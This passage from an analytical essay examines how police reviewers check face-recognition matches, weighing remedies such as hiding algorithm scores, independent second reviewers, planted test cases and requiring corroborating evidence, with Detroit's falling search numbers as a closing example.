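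Institutional oversight has weaknesses too. The agency that wants the tool writes the justification, and councillors may approve it without understanding the evidence. A 2020 New York City law requires the police to publish policies on their surveillance technology, and the investigators found that the department largely complied. Publishing a rule about supervisors evidently didn't ensure that supervisors followed it. But New York is only a partial test of the proposal, because the law requires neither evidence that review works nor approval before use, which are the proposal's main parts.

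Green's argument for banning face recognition depends on a judgement about surveillance that no experiment on reviewers could settle. His demand for evidence doesn't depend on that judgement, so a supporter of police face recognition could accept the demand and ask every force to measure how many wrong matches its reviewers catch.

### Changing how the review works

Hiding the software's output from reviewers is the remedy with the most direct experimental support. The wildlife study supports telling reviewers that the system deferred, but not what it predicted. Sargeant and colleagues, however, prefer flagging uncertain predictions to hiding them. As a compromise, reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the software's. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved decisions.

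The compromise also keeps the score available for later use, when it may be helpful. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging the ratings of one examiner and the best algorithm was more accurate than combining the ratings of two examiners. The examiners had made their judgements without seeing the algorithm's. Hiding the score accomplishes less under an alert threshold, because the officer knows that an alert requires a high score.

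A second reviewer helps, but less than if the two reviewers' errors were independent. If each reviewer accepts 20% of wrong matches and their errors are independent, both will accept 4%. But suppose half the wrong matches are easy to reject and the other half are lookalikes that each reviewer accepts 40% of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 20% overall, but both accept 8%. If a third of cases get no second check, 12% of wrong matches are accepted. Requiring two people to agree also rejects some correct matches, up to 19% if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10%.

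The second reviewer must not know what the first one decided, because in the experiment with labelled pairs, another person's verdict swayed volunteers as much as a computer's did. A supervisor who opens a file marked "match confirmed" is in the same position. The EU's rule that two people must separately verify a match would guard against this only if police forces read "separately" to mean that neither person sees the other's verdict.

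Planted test cases can keep reviewers alert and measure their performance. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If one real alert in 200 is wrong, adding 21 planted errors brings the share of wrong alerts to 10%, but Papesh and Goldinger's participants still missed too many at that level. An even mix of right and wrong alerts would take nearly 200 planted errors for every 200 real alerts. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found a less laborious method for visual searches. Short practice sessions with common targets and immediate feedback kept people's cut-off at a good level when they went back to searching for rare targets.

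Planted wrong matches may be more useful for measuring how often reviewers miss errors than for keeping them alert. If a reviewer accepts 20 of 100 planted wrong matches, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%, and a police force can use that range in the cost rule instead of assuming that reviewers are infallible. Planted cases are safest in searches of stored images, where nothing happens until the reviewer reports a result. In a live system, a planted alert could reach officers by mistake and cause the kind of mistaken stop that the test is meant to prevent.

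Requiring corroboration makes the outcome depend less on how well a reviewer compares faces. Detroit and Indiana bar police from arresting someone based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up, according to the ACLU's complaint. Under that rule, police could not have arrested Richardson without other evidence, and the obvious next step, asking where he had been that day, would have cleared him. The useful evidence in the other two cases, Dillon's vehicles and Williams's height, also had nothing to do with how alike two faces looked.

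Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that Detroit's police made nine face searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. It attributes part of the fall to the rules the city adopted in a 2024 legal settlement. Nine searches are too few to show whether a search is now less likely to lead to a wrongful arrest, and the count doesn't show how many crimes went unsolved because detectives stopped searching. Three of the searches were about murders and three about aggravated assaults, so detectives may be saving the technology for cases serious enough to justify the extra work.
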